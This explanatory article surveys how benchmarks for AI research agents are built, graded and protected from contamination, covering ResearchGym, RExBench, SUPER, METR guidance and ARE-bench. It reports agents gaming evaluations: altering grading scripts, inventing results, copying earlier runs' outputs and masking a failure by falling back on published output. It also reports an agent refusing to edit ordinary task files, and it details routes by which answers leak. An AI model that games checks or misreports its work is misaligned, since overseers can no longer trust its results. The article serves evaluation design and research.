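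The description in this experiment gives the agent roughly what a model might remember from having read the paper, so the results are also evidence about contamination. Remembering the idea would probably not have raised GPT-5's scores by much, although remembering the code could have helped more. A model that is better at implementation would also gain more from the same idea.

Newer models did not change the overall conclusion. Each agent had one run per task, limited to 24 hours and $20. OpenAI's coding agent Codex (running GPT-5.2-Codex) averaged 62% of the published scores and completed 63% of the sub-tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.5) averaged 24% and completed 43%, counting the three tasks where it had no valid result as zero. Neither matched the published method on any task. Both models date from late 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the best agents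 of October 2026.

ResearchGym lets agents call the grader while they work, so they can also reach the grading scripts. The team therefore had a second agent inspect the records of each run for altered scripts, invented numbers and similar cheating. Of 25 runs by the basic agent, some of them unfinished, it flagged 11, and manual review confirmed every flag. An adapted repository comes with evaluation code that its authors wrote for honest users, so builders can't assume it will withstand an agent looking for shortcuts.

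### Adding an experiment that nobody has published

RExBench contains one extension for each of 12 published projects. For each project, a domain expert at PhD student level or above first checked that the original code reproduced the paper's results. The expert then wrote the extension, recorded its numerical outcome, and had at least one other author validate it. Edwards and colleagues stored these solutions in private repositories on Bitbucket rather than GitHub, because developers have trained models on GitHub data and it is unclear whether that data includes some private repositories.

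The WinoDict task shows how much an instruction has to specify. The test items are pronoun puzzles, with a real word in place of the original paper's invented one. To make up an example, the puzzle might say that a trophy didn't fit in a case because it was too "polite", and then define "polite" as "of great size". The hypothesis is that overriding a known meaning is harder than learning a new word, and that the word's frequency may also matter. The agent has to do the following:

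1. Build three pools of replacement words from lists ranked by frequency: the most frequent 20%, the least frequent 20%, and all words. For adjectives, the cut-offs are 35%.
2. Replace each target word with a word of the same part of speech, inflected to match.
3. Test the language model Gemma 2 9B on the new datasets, with five examples in each prompt.
4. Save three result files, and supply one script that runs everything from start to finish.

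The instruction also specifies the libraries to use and requires the agent to leave everything else unchanged. These details make the task less like real research, where a supervisor might give only a one-sentence instruction, but without them two correct solutions could produce different numbers.

The agent submits its edits as a patch. The evaluators apply the patch to a clean copy of the repository, run it for up to 12 hours on the same hardware as the reference solution, and compare the results. If the experiment is deterministic, the numbers must match exactly. Otherwise, the experts run the reference solution five times with different random seeds and accept any result within

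mean ± 2 × standard deviation.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the mean and the spread. If results are normally distributed, a correct solution with a new seed would land inside the band about 86% of the time, rather than the 95% one might expect from two standard deviations. Edwards and colleagues fix the seeds wherever possible during grading, which should reduce this problem. They found no correct solution outside the band and no incorrect one inside it.

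This grader accepts any method that produces the right number. The OpenHands program running Claude 4 Sonnet solved the WinoDict task in three of five runs, although it edited on average only a quarter of the files that the expert had changed. The grader also catches code that runs but does the wrong thing. In another task, an agent misused a library, caught the resulting error, and fell back on the original paper's output, so the script finished without reporting a failure. Across all tasks, the same agent's code ran without errors 68% of the time but produced the right result only 33% of the time.

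That 33% was the best score in the main experiment. The agents could not run Python, so they submitted untested code. Edwards and colleagues also tried two levels of hints. The first pointed to the relevant files and facts, and the second added step-by-step guidance. With hints, the best score rose to 43%, consistent with the abstract's statement that performance stays below 44%. A later appendix reports higher scores for OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 42% without hints, 62% with the first level and 50% with both.

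RExBench's extension tasks check whether the agent correctly carried out someone else's plan, so a better experiment than the one requested would fail. ResearchGym's removal tasks give credit for any method that scores well, including one the benchmark's builders never thought of, but they need a problem where a single number fairly measures progress.

### Choosing repositories that few people know

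*SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a third kind of task, in which the agent must get somebody else's code running. Its repositories are deliberately obscure. The median project behind its 45 main problems had 14 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), compared with 12,557 for the projects in SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was selected.

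The benchmark's builders based each problem on an experiment described in the repository and, where possible, changed the dataset or model. To keep runs under ten minutes without a GPU, they added instructions such as loading only the first ten examples. Freelance experts solved each problem and recorded the exact version of the repository and of every package. The grader compares the agent's reported values with the expert's and accepts differences of up to 0.01. The builders also made 152 smaller problems by removing a section of an expert's solution and asking the agent to fill it in. They left the repository itself unchanged.

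The best agent, which used GPT-4o, solved 16.3% of the full problems and 46.1% of the smaller ones, though today's agents would surely do better. The GPT-4o agent solved 73% of the problems about running code without a graphics processor, where an error message usually shows what is wrong, but only 27% of those about loading data, which require reading the repository. Bogin and colleagues saw agents skip that reading and invent options that the scripts don't have. One would expect these errors from a model that relies on general habits in code it doesn't know, although GPT-4o might have made them in a famous repository too.

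### Where the answer can leak

An agent can find the answer during a run even if it was not in its model's training data. This is especially likely with adapted repositories because the original is still public. The agent can find the answer mainly through the version history, the network, the paper and copies of the project, and each available fix only partly blocks this access.

Git, which most projects use to track changes, keeps every saved version. If a builder deletes the method and saves the result, the agent can restore the method from the previous version with one command. If the task starts from an older version, switching back to that version leaves the later ones in the repository. The builder can fix both problems by copying the files into a new repository without their history. Traces of the method can still remain in saved notebook outputs, compiled files, the parameter names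 of trained models, or a copy of the project installed among the Python packages. The agent also loses the old commit messages, which a researcher would normally be able to read.

An agent with network access can download the original repository. SUPER leaves GitHub reachable to keep conditions realistic. It also published records of its agents' runs on GitHub, so a later agent could in principle look up a successful attempt at its own task. ResearchGym blocks a list of addresses but describes the block as part of its web search tool. The agent also has a command line in a container with web access, and a search filter alone would not stop it from downloading a repository directly. Cutting off the network would prevent such downloads entirely, but the agent could then no longer search the literature or fetch new packages and models, which ResearchGym is designed to let it do.

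In a removal task, the published paper describes the answer. Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked the papers' own pages, along with mirrors, proceedings and author sites, and limited search results by date. Their main text gives the date limit as October 2024, but the appendix gives it as 31 December 2024. With the later date, the filter would let through the two papers from October 2024, and only the block list would stop the agent from reading them. Claude Code had no date filter, so it relied on the block list alone. Such a list doesn't include later papers that summarise the method, and by October 2025 other researchers had cited the continual learning paper 24 times. An extension task doesn't have this problem because the paper doesn't contain the result of the new experiment, and RExBench deliberately gives the agent the paper.

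A fork is a copy of a repository under another user's account. Every fork of the original contains the method that a removal task withholds, and anyone can create a new fork after the builder has drawn up the block list. For an extension task, somebody may have already written the same experiment in a fork. The builder can search public forks before starting and before each new round of testing, but will miss private forks, renamed copies and independent versions. The RExBench paper also prints the full WinoDict instruction, so any reader could write a solution and put it online.

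Results from earlier runs can also leak into new ones. During early testing of ResearchGym, Claude Code searched the disk, found folders left by previous agents and copied their results into its own workspace. The team isolated the workspaces for the final runs to prevent this.

### Testing the claims to be uncontaminated

ResearchGym's main protection is that its papers are recent. The table lists when each paper first appeared and how well known it was in October 2025.

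| Task | First public version | Time after GPT-5's cutoff | GitHub stars | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and captions | 21 October 2024 | 3 weeks | 28 | 17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23 October 2024 | 3 weeks | 21 | 8 |
| Continual learning | 22 January 2025 | 16 weeks | 64 | 24 |
| Explaining time series predictions | 5 June 2025 | 35 weeks | 12 | 0 |
| Materials tokenization | 9 June 2025 | 36 weeks | 2 | 0 |

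The claim is well supported for GPT-5. The agent succeeded only once, on a paper that appeared eight months after the model's cutoff, and Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agent's method differed from the withheld one. The repositories are also about as obscure as those in *SUPER*, so the model is unlikely to have known much about earlier versions of the code.

The protection runs out quickly for later models. A model with training data through January 2025 could have seen three of the five papers, and one with data through mid-June 2025 could have seen all of them. The check against GPT-5's cutoff therefore does not automatically cover Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which came out later. For models released in 2026, a tester should assume that all five papers were available for training unless the developer gives an earlier cutoff. A high score from such a model would be ambiguous,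 unlike GPT-5's low scores. Garikaparthi and colleagues hope that others will keep adding newer papers. Adding them would restore the protection, but each new paper needs the same cleaning by hand, and scores on old and new sets would not be directly comparable.

RExBench's private solutions don't depend on dates in the same way. Their protection is weakest for COGS and Othello, the two extensions whose ideas had already been published. Edwards and colleagues say that the code for these two is either not public or not written as a change to the original repository, so some version of it may be online. The four best OpenHands agents did far better on these two tasks than on the rest. The table gives success rates without hints, calculated from the published results for each task.

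| Model | All 12 tasks | COGS and Othello | Other ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 90% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 90% | 14% |

This is what contamination would look like, but the two tasks may simply be easy. The COGS extension only requires retraining a model without early stopping. The expert solutions to both tasks add little branching logic, although two other tasks need even less and Claude 4 Sonnet never solved either without hints. Contamination also doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.5, when run with a simpler agent program called aider, solved Othello every time but never solved COGS. Two tasks are too few to settle the question, but the ten fully unpublished extensions are probably the safer measure of how agents handle new work.

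Agents may also already know the code, since some of RExBench's tasks start from repositories that are among the best known in the field, such as the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Edwards and colleagues checked whether agents did better in repositories with more stars and forks, controlling for the size of the required edit, the number of files and the paper's citations. Popularity had a statistically significant effect, which they call negligible in size. However, a tiny effect per star can add up in a repository with thousands of stars, and 12 repositories are too few to separate popularity from other things that make a task easy. Renaming the code, as SchrodingerRepo does, would be a more direct test of familiarity.

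*SUPER* has the reverse combination. Its repositories date from 2021 or later and were public well before most current models finished training, so a model may have seen them, but little about such small projects appears elsewhere on the web. Many of its answers come from experiments that no paper reports, such as training on ten examples of a substituted dataset, so a model could not have read them in the original publication. *SUPER* uses obscure projects mainly because they tend to be poorly documented and maintained, and their lower familiarity to models is largely a by-product. A builder could combine the two designs by writing private extensions for little-known repositories. The solution would then be unseen and the code at least unfamiliar, but the builder would first have to get a badly documented project working.

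## Writing a task codebase from scratch

A builder who writes the code from scratch doesn't have to delete a method or hide an original repository from the agent, but has no existing program or published score to start from. METR has published a guide to this work for outside contributors to its collection of agent tasks. According to its *Introduction*, paid submissions closed in November 2024, so the guide predates today's agents, but most of its advice would apply to any model.

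### The steps

1. Name the skill that the task should test, and write a specification.
2. Write a starting program that works but leaves clear room for improvement.
3. Write a reference solution that makes the improvement.
4. Build the grader, and run it on submissions whose correct scores the builder already knows.
5. Pilot the task on a person who didn't write it, and then on agents.

METR's guide covers all kinds of agent tasks, so it doesn't require a flawed starting program, which only makes sense when the agent has to improve code. The rest follows the guide fairly closely.

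The builder writes a specification before any code. In METR's *Specification*, it covers the prompt, the resources the agent can use, the steps to a solution and their likely bottlenecks, the time a person would need, and the scoring rules. METR offered to review specifications because design problems are easier to fix before anyone has spent much time on the implementation. Under METR's *task template*, the builder then implements the task, writes and runs automated tests, arranges a trial by another person, and documents the result.

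The ideal task in METR's *Desiderata* takes a professional at least six hours. For coding tasks, the professional is a decent engineer who knows the programming language but not the codebase. The score should lie between 0 and 1, give credit for partial success, and not penalise good work for formatting mistakes.

METR also wants technical barriers to cheating, so that nobody has to read through the agent's actions. For example, an agent asked to train a classifier and submit predictions could skip the training and label the test items itself. METR therefore recommends having the grader run the classifier on data the agent can't access. The SICK task in AIRS-Bench is open to this shortcut in principle, since a language model can judge how related two sentences are without training anything.

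METR's *Implementation* explains how to hide files from the agent, which works under an ordinary user account and can't open files that belong to the administrator. Keeping answers from the agent is harder for machine learning tasks. In METR's GPU example, the agent reaches the GPU on a second machine over the internet, so the task has to allow full internet access. A builder who copies this setup can't cut off the network to stop the agent from looking up an answer.

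For the human pilot, METR's *Quality Assurance* calls for someone with experience in the field who has no information about the task beyond the prompt and has the same resources as the agent. The tester keeps a timer, pauses it while long programs run, and logs progress about every half hour. METR encourages testers to use AI assistants, provided the assistant's developer won't train on the conversation. Using an assistant probably uncovers bugs sooner, but the recorded time may be shorter than an unaided person would need.

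How long the pilot takes also depends on how well the tester knows the code. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's measurements, Nathan Witkin reports that METR's own engineers resolved issues in its codebase 5 to 18 times faster than the outside engineers it used for comparison. Newly written code has an advantage because neither the tester nor the agent knows the files at the start.

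Trials with agents can reveal problems that a human tester would never have. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser et al., 2026) tested seven coding agents on seven model-training tasks. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the task's files for possibly malicious third-party code and refused to edit them. Kampa and colleagues told every agent in its prompt that the files were its own, and the final runs had only one refusal.

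A builder who pilots a task on only one model may fit the task to that model. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.355 on an internal set of research tasks, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why, but thought part of the gap might be because it had optimised the prompts and settings mainly for the older model.

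### An invented example

The following task is fictional, including its figures. A builder wants to test whether an agent can work out why a training program is slow. The starting program has about 300 lines in three files and trains a small language model on a public collection of news articles. It makes 4,000 updates to the model at 0.6 seconds each, so a full run takes 40 minutes. The builder has planted two inefficiencies:

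- The program converts an article into tokens every time it uses that article, which takes 0.3 seconds per update while the GPU waits.
- It pads every article to 512 tokens, although the average article has 128, so the GPU spends most of the other 0.3 seconds processing padding.

The reference solution converts all the text once, before training, and groups articles of similar length to reduce padding. Each update then takes 0.15 seconds and the full run takes 10 minutes, not counting the conversion.

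The agent has three hours on one GPU to make training as fast as possible without making the model worse. It has time for only four runs of the original program, so it will do better if it times a few hundred updates to find which parts are slowest. A competent engineer might finish in an hour or two, which makes this task easier than METR would like.

The grader copies the agent's program to a clean machine, deletes any saved models and runs the program with a new random seed. It then measures the trained model's error on articles the agent has never seen. If the error exceeds a fixed limit, the score is 0. The builder sets this limit by training the starting program several times and allowing a margin for chance variation. For programs that pass, the score depends on the running time T:

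score = log(T_start / T_agent) / log(T_start / T_ref)

| Submission | Running time | Speed-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program, unchanged | 40 minutes | 1x | 0 |
| Converts the text only once | 20 minutes | 2x | 0.50 |
| Also removes some of the padding | 16 minutes | 2.5x | 0.66 |
| Reference solution | 10 minutes | 4x | 1.00 |

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of speed adds the same amount to the score. A program faster than the reference would score above 1, so the builder would have to cap the score or write a better reference solution to stay within METR's range.

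Before any agent sees the task, the builder submits each of these four versions and checks that the grader returns the expected score. A cheating submission, such as a program that skips training and loads a finished model from another folder, is also worth testing to confirm that it gets 0.

### The kinds of memory that new files block

| What a model might remember | Do new files block it? | In the invented task |
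|---|---|---|
| The text of the files | Yes, while they stay private | No model has seen the 300 lines |
| The edits that solve the task | Yes, while the solution stays private | The reference solution has never been online |
| The project's names, layout and history | Yes | The agent has to read the files to find the slow code |
| The libraries | No | The program uses PyTorch, a standard library for training models |
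| The architecture and the dataset | No | Both appear in many public projects |
| The general method of solving the problem | No | Guides to faster training describe both fixes |

An agent could probably name both fixes from the task description, without opening any files. The builder can check this by giving a model only the description and asking what it would change, as Liang and colleagues did when they asked models to locate bugs from the text of an issue. If the model lists both fixes, the task mainly measures whether an agent can apply well-known advice in unfamiliar code. That skill is useful, but a high score would be weak evidence that the agent can find an improvement nobody has described.

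Writing new files is therefore not enough to meet METR's standard of novelty. The solution should never have appeared in public, should be unlikely to appear later, and should not be especially close to anything in the training data. Beth Barnes of METR gave contributors a more practical version of the last condition, which the invented task would fail. Looking up solutions to similar problems shouldn't make a task far easier for a person.

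To meet the standard, the builder has to change the problem as well as the files. For example, if the task is to write an interpreter (a program that runs code in a particular language), METR suggests using an invented language rather than Python, because models have probably trained on Python's own source code. The Opus 4 system card describes a similar task, in which models had to write a compiler for an unusual new language from a specification and test cases. Claude Opus 4 passed 64% of the basic tests and 9% of the advanced ones, well short of the 90% that Anthropic required. Only the language was new, however, and textbooks cover the general techniques for writing compilers.

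METR's machine learning examples are less strict. One is implementing FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention in language models, even though its code is public.

In the invented task, the builder could require the program to use the articles in date order, so that the agent can't group them by length. But too many rules like this would make the task contrived, and METR also wants tasks to be natural, with much of the difficulty coming from ordinary nuisances such as data cleaning. It's hard to make a problem both natural and unlike anything online.

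The protection also lasts only as long as the files stay private. METR tells contributors to keep tasks off the public web and make their GitHub repositories private. The RExBench team was more cautious and avoided GitHub altogether. Barnes adds a canary to evaluation material, a distinctive string of text that lets a tester check whether a model has seen it, but she doesn't consider canaries a reliable way to get the material removed from training data. METR has published the source code of many of its tasks, and Kampa and colleagues have released all of *1GC-7RC*, so later models may have seen either set of files.

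### Public solutions in METR's own tasks

HCAST is METR's set of software tasks that take people between about one minute and 30 hours. According to Witkin, METR acknowledges that around 34% of the tasks (64) have public solutions. METR used 97 HCAST tasks to measure how long a task AI agents can complete, and Witkin tried to find out how many of those have public solutions.

Witkin could confirm 35 of the 46 task families in the measurements. METR had rated 11 of the 35 as having public solutions and another 10 as public tasks without public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the measurements carry some risk of contamination. But 21 of 35 is 60%, and that is a share of families, which may contain different numbers of tasks.

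METR had not commented on Witkin's arguments when the article appeared. It had already published the 34% figure and the ratings, so the dispute is mainly over how to interpret them. Witkin argues that if models have memorised many of the solutions, nobody can tell whether their success reflects a real gain in ability.

The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. A public solution may have had little influence on a model's training, and a public task without a solution reveals much less. Exposure also gave the older model GPT-4o no measurable advantage on MLE-bench. Witkin's point about the trend is stronger. If newer models have memorized more of the public solutions than older ones did, progress will look faster than it is. METR could test this by comparing tasks that take people about the same time, some with public solutions and some without, and checking whether the difference in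 success grows with newer models.

METR's early rules suggest how public material can enter a set of new tasks. Under METR's *Bounty*, a call for contributions it replaced in March 2024, a task worth ten hours of a $100-an-hour engineer's time earned a base price of $3,000. If a solution was already online, the contributor would probably have lost the chance of a 50% bonus but still earned the base price. Barnes also told one contributor that published puzzles were still of interest, especially recent ones with few solutions online. It isn't clear how many HCAST tasks came in this way, but METR needed many varied tasks and was willing to accept some that drew on public material.

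### Seven training tasks made from familiar parts

In *1GC-7RC*, "from scratch" refers to the models, not the code. In six of the seven tasks, the agent has to train a model without pretrained weights, which are numbers already learned from other data. The paper doesn't say who or what wrote the starting programs.

Each task has a locked file, prepare.py, which loads the data and computes the score, and a starting program, train.py. The agent has 40 to 120 minutes on one GPU to write improved versions of train.py, and may not use the internet or install packages. Kampa and colleagues ran each of the seven agents five times per task in April 2026, for a total of 245 runs. The table shows the highest average any agent achieved, next to a published result for the same dataset.

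| Task | Minutes | Dataset | Starting program | Best agent average | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (bits per byte, lower is better) | 40 | TinyShakespeare | 3.438 | 2.086 | 2.120 |
| Image classification (accuracy) | 120 | TinyImageNet | 0.343 | 0.690 | 0.627 |
| Image segmentation (overlap with true regions) | 80 | Pascal VOC 2012 | 0.660 | 0.832 | None comparable |
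| Molecule classification (AUROC) | 60 | ogbg-molhiv | 0.706 | 0.778 | 0.848 |
| Table classification (accuracy) | 40 | Forest Cover | 0.806 | 0.972 | 0.969 |
| Time series forecasting (squared error, lower is better) | 40 | ETTh1 | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.375 |
| Text classification (accuracy) | 40 | AG News | 0.793 | 0.932 | 0.905 |

The best agents beat the published result on four of the six tasks that have one, though the published systems used different hardware, training times and, in some cases, data splits. For four of the tasks, the final score also comes from validation data that agents could use to choose between their attempts, so those scores are probably a little too high.

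Most of the material will be familiar to a model even if every line of the starting code is new. All seven datasets are public, and the starting programs use standard architectures. The language modelling task closely resembles nanoGPT, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains small language models. The published result in the first row also comes from nanoGPT. Four of the seven agents kept nanoGPT's default architecture and tuned it carefully.

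The winning methods were mostly well known too, such as combining the predictions of several models or averaging predictions over mirrored copies of an image. Kampa and colleagues suspect that agents rely more on memorised patterns than on reasoning from first principles. But they also wanted to measure the machine learning knowledge a model learned in training, so for their purposes much of this familiarity counts as ability. Choosing the right technique in 40 minutes still takes some judgement, and on five tasks the winner relied on a detail that the other agents missed.

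The quality of the starting program also affects the score. The overall score is the average relative improvement over the starting programs, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 0.302. It roughly doubled the accuracy on image classification, where the starting program was weak, and that task accounts for 48% of its total. Time series forecasting, where the starting program was already close to the published result, accounts for 1%. Most of the starting programs had also trained for only five passes over the data, so an agent could improve its score just by training for longer. The logarithmic score in the invented example avoids part of this problem by measuring the agent's progress towards a reference solution.

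Outright failures were rare. The most common kind occurred in three runs, when a Claude agent trained a working model that the grader couldn't load because a PyTorch feature for speeding up training had renamed the stored values. Kampa and colleagues kept the grader's strict check because other agents had used the same feature without trouble. They left the failed runs out of the averages.

### Anthropic's speed-up task

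Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test the company gives each new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original checks for correct results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

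The Opus 4 system card appears to describe the same test, since the figures match. The code trains a small language model using only CPUs, and the threshold is a 4x speed-up, which an expert's reference solution achieved. Opus 4 averaged 2.993x and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.875x, although each had at least one run above 4x.

Neither the system card's entry for this task nor the main text of the later article gives the source of the starting code. Anthropic's staff may have written it or adapted a public project. If they adapted one, Claude might remember faster versions of the same program. Even if they wrote new code, Claude would know the standard ways to speed up such programs.

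Memory of a public version seems unlikely to explain most of the rise from 3x to 52x, because the agent also has to make the changes work together and pass the checks. But this is a judgement, and Anthropic's descriptions don't provide a way to test it. Testing the agent on a second training program, newly written and equally inefficient, would help show how much familiarity with the original code matters.

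The 52x figure also implies that the starting code was far from optimal. The expert's 4x was not the maximum possible, and people with more time would presumably have exceeded it. On the scale of the invented example, with the same 4x reference, 3x scores 0.79 and 52x scores 2.85, so capping scores at 1 would have hidden most of the progress.

### Borrowed code and model-written code

Builders may be tempted to save time by copying the routine parts of a training program from a public project. A copied data loader keeps its original names and layout, and others may have published improvements to it. The agent may then have the same advantage as in an adapted repository, while the builder believes the code is new. METR's rules make reuse slightly easier by waiving the full human trial for tasks that already have evidence of being fair, such as a homework assignment the contributor once completed.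 Students often post homework solutions online, so a builder who reuses an assignment should search for them first. The completion test that Tang and colleagues used on public repositories would also work on a new codebase.

The other shortcut is to have a language model write the code. METR warned contributors that an AI assistant's developer may train on the conversation. It advised them to turn off ChatGPT's history and to avoid other assistants unless they could be sure the developer wouldn't train on their data. The guide doesn't discuss whether code written by a model is easier for models to work with. That question is still unexamined, so we can only infer the likely effects.

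Model-written code would be new in that no model has been trained on those exact files. However, a model will tend to use the file names, function names and structure that were most common in its training data, and another model will probably look for them in the same places. The code might therefore give agents some of the benefit of familiar names that Chen and colleagues measured. A model asked to plant an inefficiency may also choose a textbook mistake, which other models are good at spotting. If it also writes the reference solution, it may miss the same improvements as the agents, which would make the reference too easy to match.

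On the other hand, researchers increasingly work with model-written code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so a task codebase with a model's coding patterns may be closer to current practice at an AI company than one written by a person. The more serious concern is fairness between models, since an agent may do better in code written by its own model or a closely related one.

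A builder could measure this by having a person and a model each write a version of the starting program, with the same behaviour and planted flaws, and then testing agents from several developers on both. If all the agents did better on the model's version, its style would be making the task easier in general. If only agents related to that model did better, the task would be unsuitable for ranking models.

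## What small and tidy codebases leave out

A training program of 300 lines in three files contains only what the task needs, but a researcher's working folder also reflects earlier experiments and decisions. Suppose a researcher has spent three months training a speech recogniser. The folder has 60 scripts, including three versions of the training program, only the second of which is still used. Logs from five crashed runs show that a high learning rate doesn't work. The data loader drops recordings longer than 20 seconds because the researcher and a supervisor agreed on that in March. The supervisor also won't accept a result unless it holds for three random seeds, and nobody has written either rule down.

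An agent that joins this project can make mistakes that aren't possible in a tidy task. The table shows the likely effect of leaving out each feature.

| Feature of working code | What the agent has to do | Likely effect on the score if the task leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Find the few files that matter | Higher, because there is less to search |
| Dead ends | Learn from failed runs without copying them | Could go either way: nothing misleads the agent, but it may repeat an old mistake |
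| Outdated files | Work out which version is current | Higher, because every file is current |
| Unwritten conventions | Infer them from the existing code | Higher, because the grader doesn't check for them |
| Earlier decisions | Respect them while changing something else | Higher, because any method that works will do |
| Reviewers' standards | Write code that somebody else would accept | Higher, because passing the tests is enough |

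Most of these omissions make the task easier, so an agent's score on a tidy codebase will probably overestimate how well it would do in an ongoing project. There is reasonable evidence for the effects of codebase size, earlier decisions and reviewers' standards, but much less for the effects of dead ends and outdated files.

### Size and differences between repositories

Agents tend to do worse in larger repositories. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tested 27 models on finding the files involved in a security flaw, and all of them did better in smaller repositories. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) found a similar decline when questions about code covered the whole repository instead of a single file.

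Scores fall most steeply with codebase size in *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), where agents translate entire programs. Agents passed 91.3% of the tests on average for programs under 10,000 lines, but less than 20% for most programs over 100,000 lines. Translating a larger program also requires writing more code, so these figures overstate the effect of size on tasks that change only a few files.

*Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) comes closer to measuring how hard it is to find one's way around a repository. Three commercial agents answered questions about eight repositories, with and without a map of each one's structure. The map improved their accuracy by 1.1% in a trivial project and by 24.5% in a complicated one. The agents already got nearly everything right in the trivial project, so they had little room to improve. Even so, the result fits what Chen and colleagues found when they renamed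 familiar code, where agents also did better when they knew where things were.

Repository size may matter less once an agent has found the right area. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that agents mentioned about 50 files per task and opened only 6.5, in repositories with roughly a hundred times as many files as they mentioned. But 46% of those tasks came from Django, which models know well enough to go straight to the right directory. An agent in an unfamiliar project of the same size might have to open far more files.

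Repositories differ in more than size. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), small coding agents succeeded in 53% of their attempts in one repository and none in three others. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and merge or reject. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited, after allowing for the change itself, the agent and the project's visible characteristics.

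Russo also compared agents with people in 280 repositories that received pull requests from both. The variance in waiting time between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents. Waiting time is a poor measure of correctness, so this doesn't mean that agents' code was wrong more often in some projects. Pull request size, which authors set before any review, showed a similar difference, so part of the gap may come from the kind of work people give agents in each project.

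Adding more tasks per codebase to a benchmark doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of codebases. Suppose an agent's true success rate varies between repositories with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An average over five repositories then has a standard error of at least 15/√5, or 6.7 points, however many tasks each one supplies. With 36 repositories, the minimum would be 2.5 points. Purpose-built codebases have the same problem, and it may be worse if one person writes them all in the same style.

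### Tasks taken from the middle of real projects

ARE-bench, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most direct attempt to keep a project's history in the test. Its 75 tasks come from projects in which researchers were already working with an agent. The researchers supplied their session records and full workspaces. For each task, the builders chose one request, usually near the middle of a session, and replayed the recorded file operations up to that point. They discarded the task if the replay did not match the record.

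ARE-bench's builders didn't clean its workspaces, so they still contain drafts, old versions and the remains of failed runs. In 65.3% of the workspaces, some of the files were written by an agent earlier in the session. The workspaces average 41.1 files, which is small compared with the repositories above, so the benchmark tests how agents handle untidiness and history more than how they handle size.

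The agent gets the workspace, the researcher's request and a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, of which there are about ten per task. It doesn't see the checklist, which has 15.6 yes-or-no items on average. Some items are explicit in the request, and a competent researcher could have worked out the rest from the project at that point. A language model judges whether the work meets the items, which don't prescribe a particular implementation.

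In one task, a researcher is reproducing CylindFormer, a published method that estimates a camera's position by matching photographs to a three-dimensional scan. The official repository contained only a README, so the code had to be written from the paper. Training has started, but one part of the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) stays at zero, and each step takes about 28 seconds. The agent must fix the program and resume training without departing from the paper's method.

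Two attempts at this task got training running again, but one passed all 20 checks and the other only 16. The weaker attempt replaced a distance with its square without adjusting the corresponding thresholds, and merged two separate tests of whether parts of the photograph and the scan overlap. A grader that checked only whether training ran would have passed both attempts. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether these changes made the final model less accurate, but the researcher would no longer have been reproducing the published method.

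Seven models attempted every task three times. GPT-6.1-Sol met every item on the checklist in 66.2% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five models ranged from 25.8% to 39.6%. Most failed runs missed only a few items. The models passed between 79.7% and 92.7% of the items on average, and 47 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs missed only one or two.

To measure how much the project's context mattered, Lin and colleagues rescored the same work with parts of the checklist left out. The general checks cover what the request explicitly asked for and ordinary professional standards. The context checks add requirements from earlier requests and from the papers, code and results in the workspace. The full checklist also includes a few requirements that became obvious only when the researcher later asked for changes. The last column of the table is calculated from the published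 counts.

| Model | General checks only | With context checks | Full checklist | Runs that met the context checks, out of those that passed the general ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% | 90 of 156 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% | 71 of 156 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 64 of 157 |

The fall from about 69% is less informative than it looks. A run passes only if it meets every item, so adding items can lower the pass rate but never raise it. Suppose the builders had instead added ten items unrelated to the project's history, and an agent independently passed each one 95% of the time. It would pass all ten in about 60% of its runs (0.95^10), which alone would lower a 69% pass rate to about 41%, close to DeepSeek's actual result.

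The widening gap between the models is more telling. DeepSeek and Kimi were 0.4 points apart on the general checks and 11.6 points apart once context counted. The larger gap is well beyond the variation between each model's three rounds, and an evaluation with only the general checks would have rated the two as equals. Lin and colleagues picked these three models because their first scores were so close, so the gap had little room to narrow and may be larger than for a typical pair. DeepSeek may also be more careful in general, rather than better at using context.

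The rescoring also changed only the grader, so it shows what a general grader would miss in a real project but not whether the clutter made the work harder. To test that, somebody would have to give agents a second version of each workspace without the outdated files and failed runs. Lin and colleagues leave experiments of this kind to future work. Until then, the strongest lesson from ARE-bench is probably about grading, since a builder who kept every messy file but checked only the obvious requirements would still have scored these models at about 69%.

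The results also vary by stage of research. Averaged over the seven models, agents met all the items about data and setup in 86% of the relevant runs, compared with 57% for running experiments. Part of this difference is the all-or-nothing effect again, because a task has about two setup items but five about running experiments. But agents also did better at writing code, where they met all the items 71% of the time even though a task has more of them, about seven. Small tasks that mainly involve writing code may therefore miss some of what agents find hardest, such as deciding what to do with an interrupted run and its logs.

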